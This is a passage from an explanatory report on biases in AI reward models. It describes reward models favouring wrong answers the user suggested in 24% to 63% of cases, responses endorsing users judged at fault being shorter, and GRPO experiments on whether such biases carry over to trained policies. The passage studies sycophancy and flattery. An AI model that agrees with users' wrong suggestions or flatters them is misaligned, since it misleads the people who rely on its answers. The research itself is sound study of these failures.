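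The reward models also favoured agreement with the user. When Fein and colleagues added a wrong suggestion from the user to questions that each reward model could answer correctly, the models favoured the wrong answer between 24% and 63% of the time. Removing one direction from the internal vectors, as they did for length, did not solve this problem because it also reduced agreement with users who were right.

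These features can depend on each other. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight models to Reddit users whom other users had judged at fault in a conflict. Responses that endorsed the user's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that didn't, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour flattery. However, the GRPO experiment showed no significant change in how often policies abandoned an answer after a user questioned it.

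A bias in the reward model doesn't always reach the policy. Skywork Llama 8B penalised hedging heavily in tests by Fein and colleagues. But when Lamparth and colleagues used GRPO to train a policy against it without a length penalty, the policy's stated confidence barely changed, from 81% to 80%. It rose only when they added the length penalty.
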